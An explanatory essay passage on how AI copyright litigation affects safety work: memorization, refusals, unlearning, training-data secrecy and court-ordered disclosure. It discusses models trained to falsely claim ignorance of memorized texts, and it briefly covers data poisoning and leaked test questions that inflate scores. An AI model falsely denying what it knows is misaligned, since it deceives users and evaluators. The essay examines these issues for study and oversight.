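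The public evidence in the copyright cases mostly shows models openly refusing requests, like the one for song lyrics in Kaplan's declaration. These cases have produced no clear example of a model falsely denying that it could recite a work, although the common reply "I can't provide that" could mean the model is either unable or unwilling.

Some unlearning methods train a model to claim ignorance. Barez and colleagues describe one that pairs questions about the unwanted material with a fixed reply such as "I don't know." If the material is still in the weights, as relearning tests often show, the developer has trained the model to claim falsely that it can't answer.

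The leading laboratories' published rules favor open refusals. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model may decline without giving its reasons, but it should be open about declining and should not pass off deliberately poor work as its best. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, they should not by default mislead users, either by making false statements or by withholding information that would change a user's understanding. A model that has memorized a novel can satisfy both documents by saying it won't recite the text, but not by denying that it knows the novel.

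The rules are hard to apply because a model has no reliable list of the texts it has memorized, so wrongly denying that it knows one may be an honest error. Anyone with the weights can check a denial by measuring the probability the model gives each correct token in the passage. If each probability is 0.9, the denial is false. The developer is responsible for such denials if it trained the model to give them. Evaluators could use the same check on claims of ignorance about dangerous subjects.

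### What liability does to disclosure

Developers that fear lawsuits have reason to publish less about their training data. Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI called two collections of pirated books "Libgen1" and "Libgen 2" internally, after the site Library Genesis, but listed them as "Books1" and "Books2" in its paper on GPT-3. It also alleges that OpenAI deleted the files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns and has never deleted any other training collection. This is one side's account, and much of the detail is blacked out in the public version. But OpenAI now confirms in its brief that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on compilations of books from Library Genesis.

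Deleting the files made the models already trained on them harder to study. A safety researcher who can't search the training data can't tell whether a model was trained on a hazardous paper or inferred its contents from other texts. Nor can the researcher check whether the data included the questions in a safety test. Developers have less reason to hide data they obtained lawfully, so buying or licensing more of it should reduce the pressure toward secrecy.

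The same fear affects tests for memorization. If a developer publishes how much of a novel it could extract from its model, the novel's publisher can quote that figure in court. The music publishers have already used Anthropic's guardrails as evidence that it knew of infringement. Plaintiffs also look for such figures in academic research, as those who contacted Cooper did. Some companies may run fewer tests or share the results only with their lawyers. This would be bad for safety, because a company that avoids learning what its model has memorized also learns less about what the model would produce if it didn't refuse.

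Lawsuits also force companies to disclose information. OpenAI proposed searching its chat logs itself and handing over only conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders for all 20 million logs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Both sides could use the whole sample to calculate how often copying occurs, which they couldn't do with only the selected conversations.

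Users bore part of the burden. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of invading its users' privacy, though it says it has complied with the order. Tobitt reports in Press Gazette that OpenAI had to remove anything that could identify users before handing over the logs. The public sees much less than the parties do, because key passages in both sides' briefs are blacked out. Courts also order disclosure only of what is relevant to the claims, so a copyright case can reveal how often ChatGPT recites a newspaper without revealing how often it gives dangerous advice.

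Transparency laws apply whether or not anyone sues. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their training data. These disclosures can help a publisher decide whether to complain, but they are too general to show whether a model trained on a particular novel or a particular paper about a virus.

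### What safety researchers can reuse

Some of the work developers do for copyright holders is also useful for safety. To honor licenses and opt-outs, a developer has to record where each document came from. The developer can use the same records to find and drop a source that turns out to contain hazardous material, or one that someone has poisoned by planting text to make the model misbehave. Barez and colleagues consider undoing the effects of poisoned data one of the more promising uses of unlearning in safety, and a developer can only unlearn a poisoned source it can identify.

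OpenAI's tools for reducing memorization could also help with safety testing. For GPT-3, the company developed a search that finds nearly identical copies as well as exact ones, and for later models it also looked for phrases that recur across documents, such as popular quotations in book reviews. A safety team could run the same searches to find test questions that have leaked into the training data and would inflate a model's score.

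Safety teams can also build filters the way OpenAI did, by looking for failures and then blocking them, but they need a classifier that judges meaning instead of a list of word sequences. Copyright guardrails that already screen requests with classifiers are therefore closer to what safety teams need than a Bloom filter is. OpenAI says its campaigns against regurgitation were among the earliest uses of the training techniques it had invented to shape how models respond, so copyright and safety work have shared methods since before ChatGPT's release.

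Privacy and copyright demands have probably helped safety work most by prompting research on unlearning. Novels are convenient test material because anyone can check whether a passage has come back, and publishing the results doesn't help anyone build a weapon. But a method that makes a model forget Harry Potter has only been shown to work on material with a fixed text and a known title. Before relying on it to remove dangerous knowledge, a developer would have to repeat the relearning tests on that subject and check whether the model could work out the missing facts from what it retained.
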